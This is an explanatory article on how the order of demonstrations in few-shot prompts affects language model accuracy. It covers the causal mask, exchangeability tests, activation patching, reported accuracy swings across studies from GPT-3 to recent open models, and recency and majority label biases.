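# Demonstration order in few-shot prompts and the formation of task vectors

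## What a few-shot prompt is and why the order of its examples can matter

In-context learning is a language model's ability to do a task from a few solved examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. The user writes some input-output pairs and adds an input without an output, and the model continues the text. Researchers call each solved pair a demonstration and the unsolved input the query. A prompt with n demonstrations is an n-shot prompt. The practice spread after 2020 with OpenAI's GPT-3, which could classify text or recall facts this way.

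A small prompt for sorting film reviews, built out from a two-review example in *Calibrate Before Use* by Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), looks like this:

```
Review: Subpar acting.    Sentiment: Negative
Review: Beautiful film.   Sentiment: Positive
Review: The plot drags.   Sentiment: Negative
Review: A joy to watch.   Sentiment: Positive
Review: Amazing.          Sentiment:
```

The first four lines are demonstrations, two positive (P) and two negative (N), and the last line is the query. The right continuation is "Positive".

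Zhao and colleagues describe a few-shot prompt as three choices: a format, a set of examples, and an order for them. Four examples can be arranged in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. With a small version of GPT-3, reordering the same four reviews could move accuracy from 54% to 93%, whereas a person asked to label "Amazing." would hardly notice which order they had been given.

The 24 orders produce six label patterns: PPNN, PNPN, PNNP, NPPN, NPNP and NNPP. The prompt above is NPNP. Each pattern covers four orders, because the two positive reviews can swap places and so can the two negative ones. If accuracy differs between patterns, the arrangement of the labels may be the cause. Orders within a pattern have the same label sequence, so any difference in accuracy among them must come from which review is in which position.

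### From text to a label probability

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. At the end of the film prompt, it might give 40% to "Positive", 10% to "Negative", and the remaining 50% to all other tokens combined. To get a classification, researchers keep only the two label probabilities and rescale them to sum to one, which gives 80% and 20%. They often prefer to use the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two, which is ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39. Zero means the labels are equally likely, and a negative value means "Negative" is more likely.

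Inside the model, each token has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that is revised by each layer in turn. This design is called a transformer. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and keeps 4,096 numbers per token. The model computes next-token probabilities only from the last token's hidden state after the last layer. So any information from the four reviews has to reach that position, at the end of the final "Sentiment:", to affect the answer.

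Attention heads do the carrying. Each layer has several of them, and each head computes three shorter lists from every hidden state: a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. (The query vector has nothing to do with the unsolved review at the end of the prompt. The field uses the word for both.) The head multiplies the query vector at one token with the key vector at another to get a match score, and the higher the score, the more of the other token's value vector it copies across. For the token at position i, with q, k and v for the three vectors and d for the length of a key vector, the head's output is

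$$o_i=\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})}$$

The weights a sum to one, so each head's output is a weighted average of value vectors. The layer adds the outputs of its heads to the hidden state, and a small network then transforms each token's state separately.

### The causal mask and position

The condition j ≤ i in the formula is the causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Models that generate text from left to right have this mask in every layer.

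In the film prompt, the model therefore encodes "Subpar acting", the first review, exactly as it would if the other three reviews did not exist. If that review came fourth, its tokens could draw on the other three reviews and their labels, so the same words would have different hidden states. The last token of the prompt can draw on all four demonstrations in any order, but the order still affects its hidden state if the model has more than one layer. In the first layer, the keys and values come from each token alone, and (leaving position aside) their weighted average is the same in any order. From the second layer on, the keys and values already contain what each token took from earlier tokens, which depends on the order.

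Ok and Lee (2026) tested this property of the mask in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, using multiple-choice prompts rather than demonstrations. When they stopped the answer options from attending to the preceding passage, average accuracy over 21 models fell from 69% to 42%.

Position also has a direct effect. Many current models rotate the query and key vectors by an angle that grows with the token's position number, so the match score between two tokens depends on the distance between them. A demonstration right before the query can therefore get a different attention weight from the same demonstration at the top of the prompt, even if its content were encoded identically. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, measured this effect in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. They kept the text and the model's weights unchanged but restarted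 the position numbers inside each demonstration, so the numbers no longer distinguished one demonstration from another. On a synthetic prediction task in which order carries no information, the variance across reorderings fell about 21-fold.

So most of the order effect on that task seems to have come through the position numbers. This may not hold for film reviews, where earlier demonstrations contain more information that the model can use when it processes later ones. Chlon and colleagues go further and attribute order sensitivity to the position encoding rather than to the architecture, because small transformers that they trained without any position information showed almost none. But those models pooled their hidden states in a way that ignores order by construction, so the experiment doesn't rule out the causal mask as a cause.

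### When an order effect counts as an error

A model that reacts to order is not wrong for that reason alone. To call the reaction an error one needs a standard, and the usual one comes from probability theory. If the demonstrations are independent draws from one task, Bayes' rule gives the probability of a task T after two demonstrations as

$$P(T\mid d_1,d_2)\;\propto\;P(T)\,P(d_1\mid T)\,P(d_2\mid T)$$

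and a product does not depend on the order of its factors.

The labels in the film prompt might give the reviewer's sentiment, or they might follow another rule, such as the length of the review. In this example, the two tasks start out equally likely. One demonstration is 1.5 times as probable under the sentiment task as under the length rule, and another is 4 times as probable. In that order, they move the odds for the sentiment task from 1 to 1.5 and then to 6. In the reverse order, they move the odds from 1 to 4 and then to 6. Both orders end with a probability of 6/7, about 86%, for the sentiment task. In log-odds, each demonstration adds one term, giving 0.41 + 1.39 ≈ 1.79. The prediction for the query follows from these final probabilities, so it can't depend on the order either.

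This property, that reordering the evidence leaves the prediction unchanged, is called exchangeability. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) point out that many influential accounts of in-context learning assume exchangeable demonstrations, often without stating it. They also give the converse, a theorem of the statistician Bruno de Finetti that, under mild conditions, any predictor whose sequences are exchangeable behaves like Bayesian inference with some prior. A test of exchangeability is therefore also a test of whether in-context learning is Bayesian.

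The Bayesian standard applies only when the demonstrations are independent draws from one task. A task can drift, so that recent examples are better evidence than old ones. A teacher can arrange examples from easy to hard, and the steps of a worked solution build on each other. Chlon and colleagues built a control task in which order mattered because the first demonstration was the relevant one. Restarting the position numbers raised the loss on this task from 0.12 to 0.66, though it had barely raised the loss on the synthetic task. None of these exceptions applies to four film reviews picked at random, so an answer that changes with their order is a mistake by the Bayesian standard.

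### Tests of exchangeability in language models

The best-known test, by Falck and colleagues, checks the martingale property without permuting any examples. Every exchangeable predictor must have this property. In the test, the model generates further data points and appends them to its own prompt. These points add no new information, so the prediction should stay the same on average over many such continuations.

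They gave Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and several GPT models synthetic data, including 50 draws of zeros and ones, and compared the continuations with those of a reference Bayesian model. Most models stayed within the reference range over 25 further draws, with GPT-4 the main exception, but more models left it over 100 draws. On normally distributed numbers, every model they ran except GPT-3.5 deviated clearly, even on a short continuation. A failure on this test rules out exact exchangeability, but it doesn't measure how much shuffling four reviews would change the answer. *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (2025) also points out that a predictor can be unaffected by the order of its context and still lack the martingale property.

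On ordinary questions, the drift may be mostly limited to the first few answers. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly with its earlier answers in view. The average answer probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The martingale property requires this settling, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove the property holds. Many few-shot prompts have only about five demonstrations, so they may end before the model becomes coherent. The two situations may not be comparable, though, since the model in this experiment was seeing its own answers.

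The order of coin flips shouldn't affect an estimate of θ, the coin's chance of heads, because the probability of a sequence with k heads in n flips is θ^k(1−θ)^(n−k), which depends only on the counts. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found that models update their estimates roughly as Bayes' rule requires, except that they give older flips less weight. The researchers fitted a factor γ that multiplies the weight of all earlier flips at each new flip, so γ = 1 means no discount. The best-fitting values ranged from 0.31 to 0.91 across eight models. At Llama-3.1-8B's value of 0.88, a flip ten places before the latest has about 28% of the latest one's weight.

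The coin in this experiment switched from 75% heads to 25% halfway through, so discounting old flips is sensible, even though it looks like a clear violation. The experiment doesn't show how much of that discounting would remain if the coin's bias stayed constant.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, fine-tuned language models to predict people's choices in psychology experiments and shuffled the earlier trials in the context 50 times for each prediction. The predictions barely changed in a task where people pick the odd one out of three objects and every trial is independent of the others. They did change, as they should, in a task where each offer depended on the person's previous answer. These results cover only one task of each kind, and the models had been trained on such data. They suggest that a transformer can learn when to disregard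 order, but they don't show that an off-the-shelf model does so with film reviews.

Chlon and colleagues accept that language models are not exactly exchangeable and measure how much this increases log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to what actually comes next. They compare using a single random order of the demonstrations with averaging the model's predictions over all orders. Their decomposition shows that the expected excess loss of a single random order equals the excess loss of the averaged prediction plus an extra term that is never negative. This term is the loss added by having to pick one order, and it is zero for an exchangeable model.

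On MMLU, a broad exam of multiple-choice questions, they ran Qwen2.5-7B with eight demonstrations in 16 random orders per question. Averaging over the orders lowered the loss by only 0.0023, from 0.7235, and accuracy stayed at about 70%. Differences in the model, the task and the number of demonstrations may explain why order mattered so little here, compared with the swing from 54% to 93%. The effect of averaging also varied a lot within their own experiments. When they shuffled passages of evidence instead of demonstrations, averaging lowered the loss by 0.104 per token in a Qwen model but only 0.0098 in a Llama model of similar size.

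### Activation patching

All of these tests compare outputs. To find out which hidden states carry an effect, researchers use activation patching, also called causal tracing or interchange intervention. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes it as overwriting some of a model's internal activations during one run with activations stored from a run on a different input. *PatchLens* (2026) gives an example with three runs. "The Eiffel Tower is in" yields "Paris", "The Colosseum is in" yields "Rome", and the third run repeats the Colosseum prompt with the hidden state at one layer and one token copied in from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that hidden state was enough to cause the change in that context. If the output doesn't move, the relevant information is elsewhere. In prompts where the answer options came before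 the passage, Ok and Lee copied in option states from a run with the passage first, which raised accuracy by 6 points on average. With film reviews, one could run the prompt in the order PPNN and again in the order NNPP, copy the last token's hidden state from one run to the other at some layer, and measure how far the log-odds move towards those of the run it came from. Researchers obtain task vectors by the same operation, but copy the hidden state into a prompt that has no demonstrations.

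## How large the accuracy swings are

Four demonstrations can be arranged in 24 orders, so testing a model on the same reviews with every order gives 24 accuracies. Researchers summarise these in different ways. The standard deviation is roughly how far a typical order's accuracy is from the mean. The range is the best accuracy minus the worst. The gap between the average accuracy and the best is how much a user could gain by searching for a good order instead of picking one at random. All three are measured in percentage points, or "points" for short.

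The measures can disagree, as two invented prompts with the same mean accuracy show:

| | 23 orders at 90%, one at 54% | 12 orders at 81%, 12 at 96% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| Standard deviation | 7.2 points | 7.5 points |
| Range | 36 points | 15 points |
| Gap from average to best | 1.5 points | 7.5 points |

The two prompts are about equally sensitive to order when measured by standard deviation, but the prompt with one very bad order is more than twice as sensitive when measured by range. Even so, searching for a better order would hardly help that prompt's user.

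The range also grows with the number of orders tried, because a larger sample is more likely to include extreme results. If the accuracies are normally distributed, the expected range is about 2.3 standard deviations for five orders, 3.9 for 24 and 5.2 for 128. A range from a study with five orders therefore can't be compared directly with one from a study with 24.

Comparing accuracies can also miss changes in individual answers. The model might score 80% on film reviews under two orders but get different reviews wrong under each. If the errors don't overlap at all, 40% of the predictions change and only 60% of the reviews are right under both orders. Some researchers therefore report a flip rate, the share of predictions that change when the order does. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026), which deals with the order of answer options, instead defines a worst-case accuracy,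 the share of questions that the model gets right in every order. Testing only some of the orders makes this figure too high and so understates the sensitivity.

A model may also change its answer when the prompt stays the same. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026), an audit of 18 models that take images as well as text, measures how often the answer changes when each prompt is rerun in the same order, and subtracts that rate from the rate under reordering.

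### Spread from a finite test set

Even if order had no effect, the 24 accuracies could differ by luck. For a true accuracy p (the accuracy over an unlimited supply of reviews) and a random test set of n reviews, the standard deviation of the measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

An accuracy of 90% measured on 200 reviews has a standard error of 2.1 points. If each of the 24 orders were tested on a separate set of 200 reviews, the best and worst accuracies would differ by about 8 points on average even if order had no effect.

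In practice researchers nearly always use the same test items for every order. This removes part of the noise, because a review that is hard under one order is usually hard under the others too. Only reviews that switch between right and wrong contribute. If a share f of the reviews switches between any two orders of equal true accuracy, chance alone gives a standard deviation of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{f}{2n}}$$

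With f at 4% and 200 reviews, the formula gives 1 point, and the expected range over 24 orders is about 4 points. If errors were unrelated, f would be 18% at 90% accuracy, and the formula would give the earlier figure of 2.1 points. So noise may account for most of a spread of one or two points on a few hundred items, but it can't account for most of a 39-point range.

### Other ways in which a prompt can vary

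To measure the effect of order alone, a study has to use the same template, the same demonstrations, and the same position for the demonstration block, because each of these also affects the output.

Zhao and colleagues wrote 14 additional formats for film reviews, including conversations and imitation web pages. Some formats did better than others on average, but within every format accuracy still varied a lot with the set of demonstrations. In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) found that the template typically has more influence than the question on a model's logits, the raw scores from which it computes probabilities. The template may matter less when the prompt includes demonstrations. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that sensitivity to wording falls substantially once the prompt contains a single demonstration,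 and is lower in larger models.

Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, kept five demonstrations in a fixed order and placed the whole block at the start or end of either the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a chat) or the user's message. On AG News, a set of news items with four topics, moving the block changed up to 45.5% of the predictions of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, moving the block from the start of the user's message to the start of the system prompt changed over 20% of predictions in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and under 10% in a 70-billion-parameter one.

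These figures don't apply to reordering demonstrations within the block, because moving the whole block can be a more drastic change than swapping two reviews. When the block is at the end of the user's message, the demonstrations come after the query, so the causal mask prevents the query's tokens from attending to them. Cobbina and Zhou also give their largest accuracy change as 20 points in one passage and 50 in another, so their figures should be treated with caution.

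The choice of demonstrations is the hardest of the three to separate from order, because any set must be presented in some order. The early studies only partly separated choice from order.

### The founding results

The swing from 54% to 93% comes from testing the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. Zhao and colleagues drew ten sets of four demonstrations and tested every ordering of each set. They judged that order could matter at least as much as the choice of demonstrations. Increasing the number of demonstrations to as many as 16 didn't reliably reduce the variance across prompts.

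In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested four sizes of GPT-2 and two of GPT-3 on eleven classification datasets, using four demonstrations for most of them. The table gives the mean accuracy and standard deviation on SST-2 and on Subj, where the model classifies sentences as subjective or objective.

| Model | SST-2 | Subj |
|---|---|---|
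| GPT-2 0.1B | 58.9 ± 7.8 | 52.1 ± 0.7 |
| GPT-2 0.3B | 61.0 ± 13.2 | 54.4 ± 7.9 |
| GPT-2 0.8B | 74.5 ± 10.3 | 56.4 ± 9.1 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 66.8 ± 10.8 | 59.7 ± 10.4 |
| GPT-3 2.7B | 78.0 ± 10.7 | 49.1 ± 2.9 |
| GPT-3 175B | 93.9 ± 0.6 | 71.2 ± 7.3 |

On SST-2, the standard deviation across orders falls to 0.6 points in the largest model, but on Subj it is still 7.3 points for the same model, so scale has not solved the problem. The smallest GPT-2 has a standard deviation of just 0.7 points on Subj, but only because it is close to guessing in every order. A low standard deviation can therefore reflect either an ability to handle any order or consistently poor accuracy.

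The figures for GPT-3 175B are also the least reliable in the table. Because of the cost, Lu and colleagues ran it on only two sets of demonstrations with 12 orders each, while they ran the other models on five sets with 24 orders each. The standard deviations are calculated across sets as well as orders, so some of the spread comes from the choice of demonstrations.

The gap between average and best-order accuracy was also large. On SST-2, GPT-2 1.5B averaged 66.8% but reached 86.1% with its best orders, and GPT-3 2.7B averaged 78.0% but reached 89.8%.

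Lu and colleagues also found that a good order for one model is not necessarily good for another. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with GPT-2 1.5B and 51.6% with GPT-2 0.8B. Across all 24 orders of one set of demonstrations, the rank correlation between GPT-3 2.7B and GPT-3 175B was 0.05, which means their rankings were almost unrelated. The performance of the six label patterns (PPNN, PNPN and so on) wasn't consistent across models either.

 

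GPT-3 175B's accuracy on SST-2 has a spread of only 0.6 points across orders, so a ranking of the orders by accuracy is probably mostly noise and would not correlate with other models' rankings. A rank correlation over 24 orders also has a standard error of about 0.2. Neither problem affects the 37-point fall between two sizes of GPT-2, which is enough to show that a good order for one model can be a bad one for another.

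### Order against selection in later models

In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) set out to separate the effect of demonstration order from the effect of which demonstrations are chosen. They tested 15 models, from a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to Gemma-3 27B, plus GPT-5-nano, a small commercial model from OpenAI. For each task, they built ten sets of demonstrations, arranged each set in ten orders, and measured accuracy for every arrangement on 500 test items.

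To compare different sets "in the same order", they needed a starting arrangement. They sorted the demonstrations by label and then alphabetically, and applied the same ten permutations to every set. Order sensitivity is the standard deviation across the ten orders of one set, averaged over the sets:

$$\text{order sensitivity}=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\operatorname{std}(a_{i,1},\dots,a_{i,10})$$

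Here aᵢⱼ is the accuracy of set i in order j. Selection sensitivity is the standard deviation of accuracy across the ten sets in one order, averaged over the orders.

The average order sensitivity was 1.97 percentage points, and the average selection sensitivity was 2.25. So swapping in different demonstrations moved accuracy only about 14% more than shuffling the same ones. The difference was 9% on classification tasks and 46% on tasks where the model writes out an answer, such as mathematics problems.

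These averages probably make the effects of order and selection look more alike than they are. Testing on 500 items adds noise to both spreads. If a tenth of the answers switch between right and wrong from one prompt to another, chance contributes about 1 point to each spread, and removing it would raise the difference from 14% to roughly 19%. If every set is also balanced, with two demonstrations per label, that likely reduces the spread between sets. A given permutation then produces the same label sequence in every set, so label sequence can affect the comparison between orders but not the comparison between sets.

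Larger models were usually less sensitive to order. In the Qwen2.5 family, the order spread fell from 2.2 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 1.2 at 7 billion, and in Gemma-2 it fell from 2.0 at 2 billion to 1.2 at 9 billion. Llama was an exception, with spreads of 1.8 points at 1 billion, 1.5 at 3 billion and 2.8 at 8 billion. GPT-5-nano had a spread of 2.3 points. Li and colleagues describe it as the most sensitive to order. That is true relative to its sensitivity to example selection, but three of the open models had a larger order spread.

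The rise in the Llama family comes mostly from one dataset, DBpedia, which has 14 categories of encyclopedia entry. Llama-3.1-8B had an order spread of 8.8 points on DBpedia and only 1.0 on AG News. Its average accuracy on DBpedia was 33%, compared with 64% and 78% for the smaller Llama models. Its best order reached 64%. Llama-3.1-8B may have done far worse than the 1-billion-parameter model because it answered in a form that the scoring rule rejects.

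Measured accuracy can also depend heavily on how answers are scored. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) scored one saved set of Qwen3-8B's answers to school mathematics problems with three rules for extracting the final number, and accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 90.4%. If the order of the demonstrations affects how a model phrases its answer, a strict extraction rule could turn that change in phrasing into a large swing in accuracy.

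### Why two points and 39 points are compatible

A standard deviation of 2 points can't be compared directly with a range of 39 points. Over 24 orders, a standard deviation of 2 points corresponds to a range of about 8, and a range of 39 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10. The latter is close to the 10.7 points that Lu and colleagues found for the same model on the same dataset. The two results therefore differ by a factor of about five, rather than the factor of about twenty obtained by dividing 39 by 2.

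Much of the remaining difference comes from comparing an extreme case with an average. Zhao and colleagues quoted their range to show how large the swings can get. The 2.0 points are an average over 15 models and seven datasets, and the individual spreads run from about 0.5 to 8.8 points.

The size of the swing also depends on the dataset. Li and colleagues didn't use SST-2, but they and Lu and colleagues both used AG News and DBpedia. In 2021, GPT-3 2.7B had a spread of 4.8 points on AG News and 1.8 on DBpedia. Gemma-2 2B, a newer model of similar size, had spreads of 4.7 and 2.0. The match may be partly luck, because the studies used different numbers of demonstrations and the older figures include some variation between demonstration sets. But it suggests that order effects were already modest on some tasks in 2021, and that not every newer small model has improved on them, though Qwen2.5-3B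 clearly has, with a spread of 1.2 points on both datasets.

In *PLR*, Batorski and Swoboda (2026) searched for good orders by sampling many, scoring them on training data and gradually favouring the kinds that did well. On Subj, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 65.9% with a static order to 72.8% with four demonstrations, and from 79.2% to 86.8% with 32. On MR, another set of film reviews, the gain was about half a point in both cases. As with GPT-3 175B, order mattered much more for subjectivity than for sentiment, where it had almost no effect.

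### Picking an order on a development set

If some orders are better than others, a user with spare labelled examples can search for a good one. Li and colleagues scored 128 random orders on a development set of 1,000 labelled items, picked the most accurate, and measured its accuracy on the 500 test items. They compared this with the average accuracy across orders and with the accuracy of the order that did best on the test items themselves.

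On classification tasks, trying 16 to 32 orders reached over 98% of the best order's accuracy, and trying 128 reached 99%. On generation tasks, trying 64 to 100 orders reached over 95%. Choosing an order using about 250 development items worked nearly as well as using 1,000.

Those percentages overstate the method's benefit, because an average order often scores close to the best one already. On DBpedia, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 77.4%, which is 97% of the 80.0% its best order reached. The selected order scored 79.5%, about four-fifths of the way from the average to the best. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 65.8% and its best order reached 69.6%. The selected order scored 66.9%, less than a third of the way. Gemma 7B did slightly worse on DBpedia with the selected order than with an average one.

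The best order's score is inflated by chance. With 128 orders and 1 point of noise in each score, the highest score would be about 2.6 points above the average even if all the orders were equally good. The selected order's score isn't inflated this way, because the order was selected using other data. Its gain of 2.1 points for Qwen2.5-7B on DBpedia is therefore better evidence of a real order effect than the larger gap to the best order.

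Li and colleagues also applied the best order for GSM8K to MATH, a set of competition problems, and the best order for MATH to GSM8K. The borrowed orders did no better than random ones. Accuracy was 40.0% on GSM8K, the same as the average order, and 14.5% on MATH, where the average was 14.8%. They conclude that good orders are fragile and specific to a dataset. But each order is a permutation of an alphabetical list. Moving the fifth problem on that list to the front has no common meaning across datasets with different problems, so it would have been surprising if the benefit had transferred.

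Lu and colleagues objected that using a labelled development set to choose an order defeats the purpose of few-shot prompting, which is to work from a handful of examples. They ranked orders by a method that needs no further labels.

### Prompts with many demonstrations

Models with long context windows can take hundreds or thousands of demonstrations. In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) shuffled the demonstrations three times on five classification datasets, with 250 test items each. Shuffling flipped less than half as many predictions with 1,000 demonstrations as with ten. Accuracy had also risen a great deal by then, by an average of 36.8 points in one Llama-2 model, so fewer answers were borderline.

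Order still affected accuracy with many demonstrations. When Bertsch and colleagues sorted 1,169 demonstrations by label on Clinic-150, a set of user requests with 151 labels, accuracy fell by 25.7 points. A random shuffle of that many demonstrations scatters each label across the whole prompt, so one shuffle looks much like the next. With only four demonstrations, two from each of two labels, two of the six possible label patterns are fully sorted. Accuracy may be more stable with many demonstrations partly because random shuffles almost never produce a bad order.

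Baek, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models*, tested three rules for ordering demonstrations on Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1: random order, most similar to the query first, and most similar last. Classification accuracy was 53.9%, 53.4% and 53.9% respectively, and neither classification nor reasoning tasks showed a difference beyond the variation between runs. Sorting by similarity therefore didn't help on average, but individual orders could still differ in accuracy, because the study compared rules and not single orders.

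Order may have a different effect when demonstrations contain worked solutions rather than only labels. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 128 demonstrations that each included the reasoning behind the answer, and tried five random orders for each number of demonstrations. They report that the spread in accuracy across orders stays low on classification but grows with the number of demonstrations on mathematics and on questions about detective stories.

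Their more detailed results, from a second sample of demonstrations, are less uniform:

| Model and task | 16 demonstrations | 32 | 64 | 90 or 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, geometry | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.13 | 1.58 (90) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, geometry | 3.58 | 8.08 | 6.42 | 6.29 (90) |
| Qwen3-8B, number theory | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 1.42 (128) |
| Qwen3-14B, number theory | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.76 (128) |

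The entries are standard deviations in points. Only Qwen2.5-14B shows a steady rise, and Qwen3-14B shows none. A standard deviation estimated from five orders is uncertain by about a third, so even a doubling could be due to chance. The table supports the weaker claim that more worked solutions don't eliminate order sensitivity.

The choice of demonstrations can affect the spread in accuracy more than their number does. When Chung and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B its own solutions as demonstrations, all with wrong final answers, the spread on geometry fell to between 0.7 and 1.6 points, and accuracy rose.

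GPT-5.2 is the newest model in these tests of demonstration order. The audit of multimodal models includes the more recent Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it reorders answer options, images and passages of evidence rather than demonstrations. Chung and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the same demonstrations in two orders. They used a separate embedding model to turn each demonstration into a vector, so that an order traces a path through the vectors, and built a smooth order with gentle turns and an abrupt one with sharp turns. With 16 geometry demonstrations, GPT-5.2 scored 80.4% in the smooth order and 72.7% in the abrupt one. With 128, the scores were 75.1% and 74.5%, so the gap shrank as demonstrations were added, contrary to the trend that Chung and colleagues report for random orders. On number theory, the smooth order was ahead by 2 to 3 points at every number of demonstrations tested. Each comparison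 uses a single pair of orders built to differ, so the results don't give a typical spread for GPT-5.2, but they do show a gap of nearly 8 points in a strong recent model.

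## Majority-label and recency-label bias, and how much they explain

Majority-label bias is a model's tendency to predict the label that occurs most often among the demonstrations. Recency-label bias is its tendency to predict labels that appear near the end of the demonstrations. If a prompt contains three positive film reviews followed by a negative one, majority-label bias pushes the answer towards "Positive" and recency-label bias pushes it towards "Negative". Zhao and colleagues identified both biases in GPT-3 and argued that they help explain why accuracy varies so much from prompt to prompt.

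They also found common token bias, a tendency to predict words that were frequent in the model's training text. This bias doesn't come from the demonstrations. On DBpedia, whose categories are all equally frequent, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Across the categories, the correlation between how common a label word is on the web and how often GPT-3 predicted it was 0.67.

Of the three biases, only recency-label bias can produce an order effect by itself. Reordering four demonstrations changes neither the label counts nor the label words, so majority-label bias and common token bias favor the same labels in all 24 orders. They still affect which orders do well, because recency-label bias can add to them or cancel them, depending on the last few labels.

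### Measurements in GPT-3

Zhao and colleagues gave the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 four-shot SST-2 prompts with different label mixes and orders. They measured how often it predicted "Positive" on a validation set in which half the reviews are positive, so an unbiased model should do so about 50% of the time with every prompt. When one label was more common in the prompt, the model predicted it far more often than the other. When the labels were balanced but the prompt ended with two negative reviews (PPNN), it predicted "Negative" far more often than "Positive".

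A single final review could also outweigh the majority. One prompt led to nearly 90% "Negative" predictions even though only its last demonstration was negative. The paper prints this prompt as "P P N" but describes three quarters of its examples as positive, which is impossible with three examples, so the prompt was probably PPPN.

The same paper gives an example with only two demonstrations. Accuracy was 88.5% with a negative review first and a positive one second, but 51.3% with the order reversed. Recency-label bias alone doesn't explain this gap, because it predicts an equal lean towards the last label in both orders, and the first order did well. A constant lean towards "Negative", perhaps from the label words or the format, would explain the gap, because it would cancel the recency bias in the first order and add to it in the second. Two accuracies aren't enough to confirm this.

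With one demonstration, majority-label and recency-label bias can't be distinguished, because the only label is both the most frequent and the most recent. GPT-3 often repeated that label. Adding one demonstration to a DBpedia prompt lowered the 2.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 36.0% to 25.9%.

The biases also appear when the answers don't come from a fixed list of labels. LAMA is a collection of facts written as sentences with the last word missing, such as "Obama was born in". With four demonstrations, 50.2% of GPT-3's answers repeated one of the four demonstration answers, although repeating one was correct only 24.7% of the time. Zhao and colleagues broke this down by position:

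| Position of the demonstration | Model repeats its answer | Repeating it is correct | Overprediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.7% | 12.2% | 8.5 points |
| 2 | 19.8% | 11.5% | 8.3 points |
| 3 | 29.9% | 15.6% | 14.3 points |
| 4 | 26.8% | 10.7% | 16.1 points |

The model repeated the third demonstration's answer most often, but that answer was also correct most often. The recency effect is clearer when each answer's frequency is compared with how often it was correct. The model gave the fourth answer 2.5 times as often as it should have, and the first answer 1.7 times as often.

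The repeat rates by position add up to 97%, about twice the overall rate of 50.2%, probably because an answer that occurs in two demonstrations counts at both positions. If so, the figures by position also include some majority-label bias. They come from only three sets of demonstrations, so the difference between 8.3 and 14.3 points may partly reflect which answers happened to come third.

### A label-pull model

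A small model with invented numbers shows how these biases can turn into swings in accuracy. Each review x contributes its own evidence e(x) to the log-odds of "Positive", +1 if the review is positive and −1 if it is negative. Each demonstration then adds a pull that depends only on its label and position:

$$\ell(x)=e(x)+\sum_{i=1}^{4}w_i s_i,\qquad w=(0.2,\ 0.3,\ 0.5,\ 1.4)$$

Here sᵢ is +1 if demonstration i is positive and −1 if it is negative. The weights are all above zero, so more positive labels raise the score, which is majority-label bias. The weights also grow towards the end of the prompt, so later labels affect the score more, which is recency-label bias.

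For PPNN the pulls add up to 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 − 1.4 = −1.4. This sum is the shift, which is the same for every review. A positive review then scores 1 − 1.4 = −0.4, which is below zero, so the model labels it negative.

| Label pattern | Shift | Score of a positive review | Score of a negative review | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPNN | −1.4 | −0.4 | −2.4 | 50% |
| NNPP | +1.4 | +2.4 | +0.4 | 50% |
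| PNNP | +0.8 | +1.8 | −0.2 | 100% |
| PPPN | −0.4 | +0.6 | −1.4 | 100% |

Changing the order from PPNN to PNNP raises accuracy from 50% to 100%, but it only shifts the scores relative to zero. The model tells the reviews apart equally well in both orders, since a positive review scores exactly 2 more than a negative one in every row.

The shift for PPPN is negative, so the recency effect outweighs the majority effect, but in this example the shift is too small to change any answers. To get close to GPT-3's 90% "Negative" predictions, the model would need a larger weight on the last demonstration, reviews with weaker evidence, or a constant bias towards "Negative". A constant of −0.7 would put both kinds of review below zero.

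A constant lean also changes which pattern is best. With a constant of +1.4, PPNN gives a total shift of zero and the model classifies everything correctly, while PNNP gives a shift of +2.2 and the model labels everything positive. Label patterns can therefore rank differently on two models with the same recency weights. This could be why Lu and colleagues found no label pattern that did well across models, even if every model had a recency bias.

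The label-pull model predicts exactly the same accuracy for the four orders that share a label pattern, because the pulls depend only on labels and positions. If their accuracies differ, either the pull also depends on which review has the label, or the order affects something other than the shift.

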